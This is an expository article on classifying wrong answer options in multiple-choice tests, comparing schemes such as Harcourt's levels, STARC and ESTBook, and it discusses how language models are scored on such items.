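# Distractor taxonomies in multiple-choice testing: classifying wrong options by the error behind them, and what they show about language models

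## Wrong answer options and what they can tell a tester

Test designers call the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question distractors, because they are meant to look right to someone who lacks the knowledge or skill being tested. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) trace the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly introduced in Kansas in 1914. By 1917 the US Army was using it to test soldiers' intelligence. Machines made the tests cheap to mark, and the format spread to schools, university admissions and driving permits. Researchers later adopted it to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By Balepur and colleagues' count, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 were multiple choice.

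Most of this testing only counts right answers. A distractor taxonomy sorts the wrong options by the error that leads to each, so testers can learn from wrong answers too.

### The parts of an item

An item is one test question together with its answer options. For example:

*A coat costs $60 after a 25% discount. What did it cost before the discount?*
*(A) $45  (B) $75  (C) $80  (D) $85*

The stem is the part that contains the question. The key is the correct option, here C ($80), since three quarters of $80 is $60. The other three options are distractors, and each comes from a different mistake. Someone who answers $75 has worked out 25% of the sale price, which is $15, and added it back on. Someone who answers $85 has read 25 percent as 25 dollars. Someone who answers $45 has taken the discount off a second time. A written explanation of the mistake behind a distractor is called a distractor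 rationale, and distractors that share a kind of error form a distractor class.

Students who answer $75 and students who answer $85 both score zero, though they need different lessons. Classifying distractors rests on the premise that if each one follows from a different error, choosing it is evidence of that error. Right-or-wrong marking discards this evidence. In some subjects, suitable errors are easy to find. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018) describe a question asking for a standard deviation. Students confuse it with the variance or the sum of squares, or they confuse the number of distinct values with the number of observations, and each mistake produces a different wrong number.

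Choosing $75 is evidence of a particular error, but not proof. The student may have guessed, or may have reached $75 in a way the writer didn't anticipate. An error can also lead to the correct answer. If the coat had cost $80 after a 20% discount, the correct answer would be $100, and a student who misread 20% as $20 would also have reached it and received full marks.

### Ordinary distractor analysis

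Testers examined wrong options long before anyone sorted them by error. The usual method, distractor analysis, requires only the answer sheets. In an invented example, 200 students take a 30-item test that includes the coat question. Their mean score is 16, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 5. The tester ranks the students by total score, splits the list in half and counts how many students in each half chose each option.

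| Option | Low scorers (of 100) | High scorers (of 100) | Share of all students | Mean test score of those who chose it | Option-total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 (key) | 42 | 78 | 60% | 18.0 | +0.49 |
| $75 | 35 | 15 | 25% | 13.6 | −0.28 |
| $85 | 18 | 6 | 12% | 12.0 | −0.30 |
| $45 | 5 | 1 | 3% | 12.0 | −0.14 |

The last column measures how far choosing an option goes together with a high or low score on the whole test. Its formula is

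r = (M_D − M) / S × √(p / (1 − p)),

where M_D is the mean score of the students who chose the option, M and S are the mean and standard deviation for everybody, and p is the share who chose it. For $75 that gives (13.6 − 16) / 5 × √(0.25 / 0.75), or −0.28. A negative figure is what a tester wants from a distractor, since it means that the option draws weaker students more than stronger ones. A positive figure is a warning. If the best students favour a "wrong" option, the wording may be ambiguous, or the option may be defensible.

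The formula can mislead on hard items, because M includes everyone who chose another distractor. In an example from Testa and colleagues, 12% of students choose a distractor whose correlation is +0.05, which looks like a fault. Comparing only these students with those who chose the key gives a correlation of −0.15, so the distractor passes.

The $45 option also fails because hardly anyone chooses it. As a rule of thumb, testers call a distractor non-functioning if fewer than 5% of test-takers choose it. Either few people make the mistake behind the $45 option, or those who do notice that a coat can't have been cheaper before the discount. The option takes time to read and gives the tester almost no information. The 5% threshold is too strict for easy items, though, because when 95% of students answer correctly, at most one distractor can reach it. Testa and colleagues therefore also calculated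 the share each distractor would get if the wrong answers were spread evenly, and made allowance for any distractor that reached that share.

Many distractors fail. Testa and colleagues examined 635 of them in a statistics exam at the University of Turin, and 68.5% met two criteria: at least 5% of students chose them, and choosing them correlated negatively with test score. *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests* covers 3,819 distractors from sixteen university tests, and 45% of those failed one criterion or the other.

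This analysis can't separate one error from another. The $75 and $85 options have almost the same correlation, so a tester who had only the last column could not guess that one group misunderstands what the percentage is taken of and the other misreads the percent sign. The tester also needs the rationales, which have to describe mistakes people really make.

### Distractors from students' own mistakes

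One way to find such mistakes is to ask the question without options and collect the wrong answers. Ali, Carr and Ruit (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Scores Obtained on Multiple-Choice Questions*, tried this with six successive cohorts of first-year medical students at the University of North Dakota. The test was a practice exam on the microscopic anatomy of the nervous system, and the analysis covered 23 items. In the first four cohorts a random half of the students got the items with options, and the rest had to write the answer in. The researchers then took 31 distractors that nobody had chosen, replaced them with common wrong answers from the written version, and gave the revised test to the last two cohorts. (They also cut one dead option from each of five items.)

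To judge validity, meaning how well the scores reflect what students know, they treated the written version as the truer measure and worked out how easy the multiple-choice version ought to be. If 60% of students can write the correct answer and the item has five options, then a fifth of the remaining 40% should hit the key by luck, and the expected figure is 68%. The original items were easier than that. Students got 82% to 85% right, on average, against an expected 74% to 78%, a gap of 0.40 to 0.59 standard deviations. In the sixth cohort, with the new distractors, they got 79% right against an expected 76%, and the gap shrank to 0.15. (The fifth cohort had no written version to compare with.)

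The evidence on reliability is weaker. Ali and colleagues measured it with Cronbach's alpha, an index that normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the items on a test tend to rank the same people in the same order. Alpha was 0.80, 0.61, 0.43 and 0.64 in the four cohorts that took the original items, and 0.74 and 0.78 in the two that took the revised ones. Both later values are clearly higher than all the earlier ones except the first, which the researchers attribute to a few very weak students who widened the range of scores. The number of functioning distractors per item did not rise consistently either. It reached 1.65 in the fifth cohort but was only 1.00 in the sixth, about the same as at the start. The study is decent evidence that real mistakes make better distractors than invented ones, but with 23 items, one subject and about 30 students in most groups, it is too small to show how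 much better they are.

### What a usable taxonomy needs

A rationale explains one option in one item. To generalize about a test-taker, a tester has to group rationales into classes. Several lists of criteria exist for judging taxonomies of any kind. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies (2025)* gives seven criteria, four of which matter most for distractors.

Classes should not overlap, but they easily can. One coder might classify the $75 option as a faulty calculation, and another as a misreading of which price the 25% refers to. A taxonomy needs a rule for such cases, or the same wrong answer will be counted twice or classified inconsistently. Having several options in one class does less damage, provided that the tester counts by class. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors (2026)* reports that in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation,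 a physics test, a misconception leads to a single distractor on some questions and to more than one on others.

The classes should also cover all the options, and a large "other" class is a sign that they don't. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops (2026)*, which builds a taxonomy of beginners' programming mistakes, revises its classes until a representative sample of cases has been classified and the last round has not added, merged or split any classes.

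Different people should put the same option in the same class. Researchers commonly check this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for chance. If two coders agree on 80 of 100 distractors, and chance would have produced 40 agreements, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.67. Testa and colleagues also got 0.67 when two of them sorted statistics items by the kind of thinking required. They took 0.60 as the acceptable minimum and settled the disagreements by discussion.

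The last and hardest requirement is that a class should predict behaviour. If $75 marks a misunderstanding about which price a percentage applies to, students who choose it should also choose the corresponding option when the question is about a population that has grown by 10%. If they don't, the class describes the options but doesn't help predict what students will do. These requirements also conflict, because finer classes may predict better but coders will agree on them less often. The right balance depends on the purpose, a point that *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies (2026)* draws from earlier work on taxonomy quality. A teacher needs classes that match lessons, while someone comparing two language models may be content with broader ones. The published schemes differ according to their purpose.

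### Three ways to put an item to a language model

It is usually clear which option a student chose, but less clear which option to count as a language model's answer. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A tester can get an answer to the coat question from the model in three ways, which may give different wrong answers.

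The first is to have the model name a letter. The prompt contains the stem and all four labelled options, and the tester either takes the letter with the highest probability as the next token or lets the model write a reply and reads the letter from that. An option's position can affect the model's choice. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, so that each option appeared in every position. The model's choice, tracked by content rather than letter, changed at least once on 20% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and on 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. Newer and larger models may well be steadier, but a tester who tries only one order and gets B could record a preference for the second position as a misunderstanding of percentages.

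A model's most probable first letter can differ from the answer it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two across six models and found that they differed on 9% to 51% of MMLU questions. A chat model may open with "Sure" or decline to answer, and then the letter probabilities at the first token are a poor guide to what it writes.

The second way is to leave the letters out and compare the probabilities of the options themselves. The tester appends each option in turn to the stem and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset (2026)* sets out the sum for an option y with ℓ tokens after a prompt x:

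L(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁).

Every extra token normally lowers an option's total log-probability, so testers often divide the total by the number of tokens, ℓ. This correction can change which option scores highest. For example, a two-token distractor with a total of −4 beats a six-token distractor with a total of −9, but after division the longer one is ahead, at −1.5 against −2. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected (2026)* points out that word frequency also affects the result. A distractor can therefore score highest because its wording is common.

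Scoring each option by its probability also keeps the model from weighing the options against each other, which matters a great deal for some questions. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models both by having them name a letter and by comparing option probabilities. On MMLU, they averaged 63.6% correct when naming a letter and 40.1% when scored by probability. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, they averaged 34.4% when naming a letter and 70.8% when scored by probability. These averages don't show which distractors gained, but on MMLU at least 23 answers in every hundred must have moved from the key to a distractor with no change in the model or the question. The choice of scoring method can also distort comparisons between models. Developers of closed models often withhold the probabilities, so *The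 CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scored open models by probability and closed ones by the text they wrote.

The third way is to let the model write a free answer, usually without showing it the options. This removes any help from the options, which can be large. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. In one of their examples, DeepSeek v3, a much larger model, chose the correct option but wrote a wrong answer when it saw only the stem.

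A free answer may match none of the distractors, which is a problem for someone studying errors. If the model writes $70 for the coat, the item has no error class for that answer. When the answer does resemble an option, a second language model usually does the matching, and *Mind the Gap (2025)* notes that different second models can give inconsistent results. Hanna and Feng found that matching by similarity of wording and meaning lowered accuracy considerably when the answering model had not seen the options. In that case, a right answer may be recorded as a wrong choice because of a matching error.

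## Schemes that classify options by kind of error or depth of understanding

A tester can sort the wrong prices in the coat item by the kind of mistake behind each one or by how much the student seems to understand. Ranked by understanding, $75 probably comes highest, since a student who chose it knows that a percentage is a share of something and that the coat cost more before the sale. A student who read the percentage as dollars and chose $85 may know only that the coat cost more, and one who chose $45 has missed even that.

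Classifying distractors by kind of error helps a teacher decide what to explain next. Ranking them by depth of understanding lets the tester give partial credit and average a student's levels over a whole test, but it also assumes that every error fits on a single scale from less understanding to more. Wind and Gale (2015), in *Diagnostic Opportunities Using Rasch Measurement*, make a similar distinction among the statistical methods for such tests. Testers can treat distractors that contain parts of the right answer as a "hierarchy of correctness" and score each one, and some models allow two options to share a score. For distractors that represent unordered misconceptions, testers need methods that treat the options as separate categories.

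### Harcourt's reading levels

In October 2004 Harcourt Assessment, a US test publisher, applied for a patent on a ranked scheme. In the application, *Test item development system and method*, Jorgensen, Van Houten-King and Gardner (2006) object to the usual practice of making all the distractors in an item equally attractive. Such distractors often reflect the same failure of understanding. When a question asks for the main idea of a passage, for example, each wrong option is likely to be an important detail from it, so a teacher learns little from which one the student picked.

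Their remedy is a "taxonomy of understanding" with as many levels as the item has options. A four-option reading item has one distractor at each of Levels 1 to 3, and the key is Level 4. One of their examples asks for the main idea of "The Tortoise and the Hare":

| Level | Option | What the level stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turtles and rabbits make good pets. | The student relies on prior knowledge or stray fragments, and the answer does not come from the text. |
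| 2 | Turtles run more slowly than rabbits. | The student understands details but does not connect them into even a weak conclusion. |
| 3 | Anyone can win an important race. | The student interprets the text but reaches a secondary or weaker conclusion. |
| 4 | Slow but steady progress can pay off. | Correct |

A student can choose the first option after reading only the title. The third requires some thought about how the race ends and what follows from it. The second is harder to classify because, although it is a detail of the story, most children already know that turtles are slow. A student who chose it may have understood no more of the text than one who chose the pets.

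Jorgensen and colleagues expected a conventional version of this item to have three Level 3 distractors for grades 3 to 12, and three Level 2 distractors for grades 1 and 2. When the distractors are spread over the levels instead, older students may find the pets option so easy to reject that almost nobody chooses it, which makes it a non-functioning distractor.

The scheme relies on patterns over many items. Software collects the distractors that each student chose and looks for a recurring level within one concept, such as main ideas or the order of events. It does the same for the class, so that a teacher can see whether many students share a problem. (The application has a parallel set of levels for mathematics.)

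Students who repeatedly choose options at the same level can still be making different errors. In another example, the question is what a baker should do right after putting cookies in the oven, and the key is to set the timer. The Level 1 option, getting some milk, comes from knowing about cookies. The Level 2 option, setting the oven temperature, comes from misunderstanding the word "after", and the Level 3 option, taking the cookies out to cool, comes from skipping a step. In the fable, Level 2 stands for an unconnected detail instead, so two students with a run of Level 2 answers might need quite different help.

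The vocabulary items fit the levels even less well. In one, test-takers choose a word or phrase that means the same as "disappears" in a sentence about frogs and toads losing their tails as they grow up. The key is "vanishes". The distractors are "disagrees", a look-alike word, at Level 1; "can be seen", an antonym, at Level 2; and "becomes small", which is close in meaning but imprecise, at Level 3. The general descriptions of the levels refer to details and conclusions, so they give little reason to rank an antonym below a near-synonym.

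### Levels tied to a topic

Briggs, Alonzo and colleagues (2006) gave the ranking a more specific basis in *Diagnostic Assessment with Ordered Multiple-Choice Items*. Each option in an ordered multiple-choice item corresponds to a level in a model of how students come to understand one topic. Science educators call such a model a learning progression.

Chen, Gotwals and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Item Formats when Locating a Student*, used items of this type to study how students understand the movement of carbon through living things and the air. Their progression has four levels. At Level 1, students describe visible objects and events. At Level 2 they recognize that hidden parts and mechanisms are involved, and at Level 3 they can reason about large-scale processes but can't consistently trace matter and energy through them. Level 4 students can, using atoms and molecules.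 One item asks where most of an oak tree's weight comes from:

- the tree's natural growth (Level 1)
- sunlight, which the tree uses for food (Level 1)
- nutrients from the soil (Level 2)
- carbon dioxide and water (Level 3)

Two distractors here share a level, which Harcourt's design tries to avoid. The key is only at Level 3, so a student can answer correctly without reaching the top of the progression.

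Chen and colleagues checked the levels by asking students to explain their choices in writing. Raters placed each explanation on the same progression, and the researchers compared its level with that of the chosen option. They did this for six items, using a set of 1,500 test papers from twelve teachers' classes in Michigan. The two levels matched for 64% of responses on the best item and 31% on the worst. On the oak tree item, they matched for 57% of responses, and in another 33% the option was at a higher level than the explanation, often because students recognized that carbon dioxide and water were the answer but couldn't explain how these add weight. On an item about a burning match, the opposite mismatch was more common. There, 35% of explanations reached a higher level than the chosen option, partly because the item had no Level 4 option.

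These figures are modest, especially since many matches would occur by chance with only three or four levels. However, the written explanation is an imperfect standard. Chen and colleagues cite Alonzo and Steedle (2008), who found that ordered items came closer than open-ended questions to bringing out students' ideas as an interview would. Even so, a single choice is weak evidence of a student's level, and a tester would want answers to several items before judging it.

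### Concept inventories

A concept inventory is a test whose distractors are known misconceptions about a subject. Each class of distractors is a kind of error, such as "the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer", and the test writer need not rank the classes. The Force Concept Inventory, which Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer published in 1992, is a well-known example in physics.

The misconceptions usually come from interviews, open-ended tests or published research. For *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)*, physicists, teachers and psychologists combined research on naive ideas about motion with teachers' experience of wrong answers. Once written, an inventory is easy to use on a large scale. *Using distractor-driven standards-based multiple-choice assessments and Rasch modeling* reports on 91 chemistry items that 13,360 students answered.

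*Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science* (Sadler, 1998) describes a 47-item astronomy inventory with four misconceptions in every item. On the cause of night and day, 66% of responses were correct, and 26% gave the Earth's movement around the Sun. On why summer is hotter than winter, only 12% chose the key, that the Sun is higher in the sky, while 45% chose a change in the Earth's distance from the Sun and 36% chose a change in the northern hemisphere's distance. Blind guessing would have produced 20% correct answers, so the two popular misconceptions evidently attracted many students who would otherwise have guessed the key by chance.

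Researchers can add a ranking to an existing inventory. *Applying a force and motion learning progression over an extended time span* adapted the Force Concept Inventory by coding its questions to the levels of a learning progression. The two types of scheme can therefore use the same items, if someone justifies the ranking.

### STARC: tying each option to the passage

STARC (Structured Annotations for Reading Comprehension; Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) is a scheme for writing reading items that classifies wrong answers by kind of error and also ranks them. Every item has four answers of fixed types, and the writer marks the parts of the passage they refer to. Berzak and colleagues also tested whether the classes behaved as intended.

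Type A is the key. To choose it for the right reason, the reader has to understand the *critical span*, the part of the passage with the information needed to answer. The key normally doesn't repeat the span's exact wording, so readers can't find it by matching words. Type B reflects a plausible misunderstanding of the same span. Type C refers to a different part of the passage, the *distractor span*. It may borrow words from that span or state a fact from it that doesn't answer the question. Type D sounds plausible but has no support anywhere in the passage.

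One item has a passage about Bolivia winning an exemption from the 1961 Convention on Drugs so that its indigenous people could chew coca leaves. The question is what the convention was for. The correct answer, A, is to regulate international drugs policy. B, to discuss whether indigenous Bolivians should be allowed to chew coca, confuses the convention with the recent dispute about it. C refers to the legal status of Bolivia's constitution, which the passage mentions for another reason. D, to negotiate the extradition of drug traffickers, is a reasonable guess for someone who hasn't read the passage.

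The letters also rank the answers by how much comprehension they suggest. Berzak and colleagues take B as a sign that the reader found the right information but misunderstood it, C as a sign of some attention to the passage, and D as no evidence of comprehension.

Their guidelines are meant to keep readers from identifying the correct answer by its form. Answers should have similar lengths, and the phrasing should not repeatedly single out one type of answer. The guidelines also discourage making B the opposite of A, because a test-taker might then ignore the other two options. This rule limits the number of plain contradictions, which matters for comparisons with other schemes.

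#### The span-removal experiments

Berzak and colleagues used the scheme to write OneStopQA, a set of 486 questions on 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles. Each paragraph has three versions of different difficulty, which gives 1,458 pairs of paragraph and question.

They then tested RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019, with parts of the material missing. They retrained it for each condition so it could adapt to what remained. If the classes work as designed, removing the distractor span should make C less attractive, and removing the critical span should make the key hard to find. They also tested online readers, who got a bonus for each correct answer, and twelve students in a laboratory. The table gives the percentage of answers of each type.

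| Reader and material | A (key) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, everything | 86.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa, only the critical span of the passage | 87.3 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa, no distractor span | 87.2 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| RoBERTa, no critical span | 41.1 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 23.5 |
| RoBERTa, no question | 68.8 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| RoBERTa, no passage | 37.2 | 19.0 | 19.9 | 23.9 |
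| RoBERTa, neither question nor passage | 34.7 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 24.9 |
| Online readers, everything | 80.7 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Online readers, no passage | 31.9 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 27.5 |
| Laboratory readers, everything | 95.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The critical span contained the information the model needed from the text. With the span removed, the model answered 41.1% of questions correctly, only 3.9 percentage points more than with no text. It did as well with the span alone as with the full text.

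The evidence for C is good but rests on small counts. Removing the distractor span cut C answers from 3.0% to 1.7% (from about 44 answers to 25), and leaving only the critical span cut them to about 9. Removing the question gave a stronger result, with C answers rising to 13.3% while D answers stayed near 2%. The definitions predict this, because a reader can rule out D from the passage alone but needs the question to see that C doesn't answer it.

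The model chose C less often without the critical span (14.9%) than with no passage at all (19.9%). One might expect the opposite, since the distractor span was still there in most cases. Berzak and colleagues did not explain this result. Perhaps the remaining text gave the model evidence that the C answer belonged to some other question.

The experiments provide less evidence about B. They show that a reader with the critical span can dismiss most C and D answers, leaving mainly A and B, but not that someone who chose B misunderstood the span in the way the writer had in mind.

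#### Error shares

Choice rates depend on how many answers were right, which makes it awkward to compare a strong reader with a weak one. The error share removes this difference. For a distractor class k it is

error share of k = choice rate of k / (100% − choice rate of the key).

RoBERTa got 14.0% of its answers wrong, and 8.9% of all its answers were B, so B accounts for 64% of its errors (8.9 / 14.0).

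| Reader | Wrong answers | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 14.0% | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Online readers | 19.3% | 53% | 35% | 11% |

Berzak and colleagues emphasize that the order is the same for the model and for people: B, then C, then D. But C accounts for about a third of the people's errors and only a fifth of the model's. This gap is probably real, since the figures come from roughly 204 wrong answers by RoBERTa and 375 by the online readers. However, the readers saw only 20 of the 30 articles, and some may not have been paying attention. The laboratory readers made about ten errors, too few for useful shares.

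The RoBERTa figures describe one model from 2019 after training on this type of question, and current models are far more capable. The human shares also partly reflect how the researchers edited the items. In a pilot, they flagged any distractor that more than 30% of readers chose after seeing the passage, and then revised the items. These revisions would tend to lower the shares for the most tempting distractors, whatever their type.

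People and the model also guessed differently without the passage. People had a stronger preference for D, presumably because it fits general knowledge. The model guessed correctly more often, and both guessed correctly on only 12% of the questions. Similar error shares with the full passage therefore don't mean that a model and a person arrive at their answers in the same way.

#### Why item quality matters

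An option marked wrong can reveal an error only if it is actually wrong. Berzak and colleagues asked three people to judge each item in a sample from OneStopQA and from RACE, a much larger collection of reading questions from school exams. All three agreed that 3.4% of the OneStopQA items and 18.3% of the RACE items lacked a single correct answer. Allowing for such items, the researchers estimated the highest meaningful score at 97.9% for OneStopQA and 88.8% for RACE. The laboratory readers scored fairly close to these limits, at 95.3% and 84.7%.

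RACE questions were also easier to guess. Without the passage, RoBERTa answered 47.1% of them correctly, compared with 37.2% of OneStopQA questions. With the passage, the Stanford Attentive Reader, an older and weaker model, scored 42.8% on RACE and 34.3% on OneStopQA, which suggests that simple word matching worked less well on OneStopQA. Checking for these problems before classifying the distractors in an existing exam reduces the risk of recording a defensible answer as a misunderstanding or a lucky guess as comprehension.

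### ESTBook's four kinds of error

Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, needed classes that would cover more than reading. Their benchmark, ESTBook, which they revised in 2026, has 10,576 questions from five admissions and English-language tests: the SAT, GRE, GMAT, TOEFL and IELTS. They define four classes of distractor:

- A direct contradiction states the exact opposite of what the text or data say.
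- An out-of-scope option relies on information that the question and its text don't give.
- A partial truth quotes the text accurately but misapplies it to the question.
- An execution error follows from a common slip in arithmetic or a misused formula.

The classes are unranked and describe what is wrong with an option, so software can look for some of the signs, such as words shared with the passage. Tang and colleagues also give a second list, organized by task, which describes the skill that failed. It includes vocabulary gaps, grammar deficits, failures to find information and errors in matching text to a chart. A single distractor can belong to both lists, so testers who report "the ESTBook class" of an error should say which list they mean.

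The four classes are broad. All three wrong prices for the coat, for example, would probably count as execution errors.

### Where the schemes disagree

The table below applies three of the schemes to the same distractors. The Harcourt levels for the reading and vocabulary options come from the patent application. The STARC and ESTBook entries are based on those schemes' definitions, and another coder might classify some of the options differently.

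| Distractor | Harcourt | STARC | ESTBook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable: turtles and rabbits make good pets | Level 1 | D | Out of scope |
| Fable: turtles run more slowly than rabbits | Level 2 | C | Partial truth |
| Fable: anyone can win an important race | Level 3 | B | No clear class; partial truth is closest |
| Recipe: set the oven temperature | Level 2 | B or C | Partial truth |
| "Can be seen" for "disappears" | Level 2 | B | Direct contradiction |
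| "Becomes small" for "disappears" | Level 3 | B | No clear class |
| "Disagrees" for "disappears" | Level 1 | No clear type | No clear class |
| $75 for the coat | Uses the mathematics levels | Not covered | Execution error |

Ordered items and concept inventories are not included because their classes are specific to a topic. For example, reading has no general equivalent of level 2 in the carbon progression or of a belief about the Earth's distance from the Sun.

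For the fable, Harcourt and STARC both rank the unsupported option lowest, the irrelevant detail in the middle and the faulty interpretation highest. ESTBook also separates the first two but has no obvious place for the third, which is a weak conclusion and doesn't quote the story.

Coders need the rationale to classify the wrong option in the recipe item as type B or type C, because the option and the text alone don't show why a student would choose it. Setting the temperature is a real step, and a student might choose it by misreading "after" (type B) or by looking at the wrong line of the recipe (type C). Under ESTBook's definitions, the option is a partial truth either way, so coders would probably agree more easily, but they would lose the distinction between the two errors.

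Distractors based on look-alike words don't fit these classes well. "Disagrees" neither contradicts nor quotes anything, and it fits poorly as an out-of-scope option. STARC has a similar problem because its types describe errors about a passage, while this may be an error in reading a single word. A tester who wanted to include vocabulary items would need another class.

The schemes disagree most about the antonym. Harcourt ranks it one level below the near-synonym. In STARC, both would count as misunderstandings of the critical span and so share the highest rank for a wrong answer.

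### Is an antonym a lower error than a near-synonym?

Harcourt's order is defensible if the aim is to measure how well a student has understood the passage. A student who thinks "disappears" means "becomes small" has the right general idea and will understand most of the sentence about the frogs. Thinking it means "can be seen" is a more serious error because it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

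But the two options may also call on different knowledge. A student who has never met the word "disappears" could use the context and choose "becomes small", knowing that tadpoles' tails shrink. A student who chooses "can be seen" may have recognized "appears" but overlooked "dis-" and failed to use the context. It isn't obvious which of them understands more. A student who knows the word could also choose "can be seen" by misreading the question as asking for its opposite.

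Response data can test the order. In a model that the statistician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972, the probability that a student of ability θ chooses option k is

P(k | θ) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_h exp(a_h θ + c_h),

where the sum runs over all the options. The number c_k reflects how popular the option is overall, and a_k how its appeal changes with ability. For any two options j and k, the log of the odds of choosing j over k is

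(a_j − a_k) θ + (c_j − c_k).

If a is larger for the near-synonym than for the antonym, then among students who get the item wrong, the preference for the near-synonym grows with ability, as Harcourt's ranking requires. If the values are 0.5 and −0.5, for example, each one-unit increase in ability multiplies the odds of choosing the near-synonym over the antonym by e, or about 2.7. If the two values are equal, the choice between these options is unrelated to ability, even if one is much more popular than the other.

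Sadler used a version of this model with an extra category for guessing, and found that the options for some questions peaked in a convincing order as ability rose. On the question about the seasons, the option about the Earth's distance was most popular at an ability of −0.1, measured in standard deviations from the average. The option about the northern hemisphere's distance peaked at 1.2, and the correct answer reached 50% at 1.7. Another question asked how far apart two grapes should be in a scale model of the Sun and a nearby star. The correct answer was 100 miles. The wrong answers of 1 foot, 1 yard, 100 yards and 1 mile peaked at −0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, so students' errors came closer to the correct distance as their ability rose.

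However, more able students were not always more likely to answer correctly. On the night-and-day item, the weakest students chose the key 63% of the time, middling students 46%, and the strongest nearly always. In the model, almost all of the weakest students' answers were guesses, while middling students more often held the misconception that the Earth's movement around the Sun causes night and day. Sadler suggests that such misconceptions may be a stage on the way to understanding. If so, a scheme that places a lucky guess at the top level and a misconception at a lower one ranks some students in the wrong order.

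Other distractors have no clear order. *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (2019) applies the same idea to every option on a 47-question test and finds many ties. On one question, the analysis separates the higher-ranking distractors but leaves three tied at the bottom, even though one of the three attracted 36% of responses and another only 1%.

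For "disappears", the test would need enough students who chose each wrong option and an independent measure of their reading. It would also have to cover several words, since students might choose one antonym for reasons specific to it. A tester who lacks such data can still record the antonym and the near-synonym as different kinds of error without ranking them.

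## Partly true options and options the text does not support

Harcourt's levels, STARC and ESTBook all distinguish statements that the passage doesn't support from details that are in the passage but don't answer the question. Coders can usually tell them apart by asking whether the text supports the option and whether the option, if true, would answer the question.

Take this invented passage:

*Water expands by about 9% when it freezes. One night in January the temperature fell to −8°C, and the pipe to the Hills' garden tap froze and burst. The indoor pipes, which are insulated, did not freeze. A plumber replaced the broken pipe the next day.*

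If the stem is "Why did the pipe to the garden tap burst?", the options fall into place as follows:

| | Would answer the question | Would not answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the text | Water froze in it and expanded. (key) | The indoor pipes are insulated. (partial truth) |
| Not supported by the text | Someone had fitted it badly. (out of scope) | Burst pipes can ruin a carpet. (out of scope) |

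Some unsupported options also conflict with the text, such as "The water in it shrank as it froze". These are direct contradictions.

Many items, like the one about the coat, have no passage, so coders have to judge whether an option is true by accepted knowledge. Few options in such items are out of scope, because test-takers may use anything they know.

### Four forms of partial truth

The insulated pipes are the simplest kind of partial truth, a true statement that answers some other question. Three more forms are common, and all four can be written for the same passage:

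| Form | Question | Key | Partial truth | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement that answers another question | Why did the garden pipe burst? | Water froze in it and expanded. | The indoor pipes are insulated. | It explains why the other pipes survived. |
| Statement with one false part | Which pipes froze? | The garden pipe | The garden pipe and the indoor pipes | The indoor pipes did not freeze. |
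| Correct principle stretched too far | What can a reader conclude about freezing? | Water takes up more room as ice. | Liquids take up more room when they freeze. | The passage covers only water, and most liquids shrink. |
| Near-miss that fails one condition | What was the first thing to happen after the pipe froze? | It burst. | A plumber replaced it. | It happened after the freeze, but not first. |

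In two of these forms the option as a whole is false or unsupported, so coders have to break it into separate claims and check each one. "The garden pipe and the indoor pipes" contains the right answer and adds a false one. "Liquids take up more room when they freeze" includes the right answer as a special case. Contradictions can also contain true claims, such as the claim that the water froze in "The water in it shrank as it froze." Coders can call an option a contradiction if it reverses the claim that answers the question, and a partial truth if it keeps that claim but adds something wrong.

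Published definitions are often narrower. Tang and colleagues require the option to misapply an accurate quotation, which fits the insulated pipes example but not an option with a false part. *The Impossible Test* (Noever and McKee, 2024) uses fourteen types of distractor, several of which would count as partial truths here. One type is nearly correct but fails a single critical criterion, such as "oxygen" for "ozone" in a question about the ozone layer. Another is too broad or too narrow, and a third combines correct elements in the wrong way.

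They also use "out of scope" differently, to mean a related topic outside the question's focus, such as planetary orbits in a question about gravity on Earth. A true statement about orbits would be a partial truth by the definitions above, so a model's rates of "out-of-scope" errors under the two schemes can't be compared.

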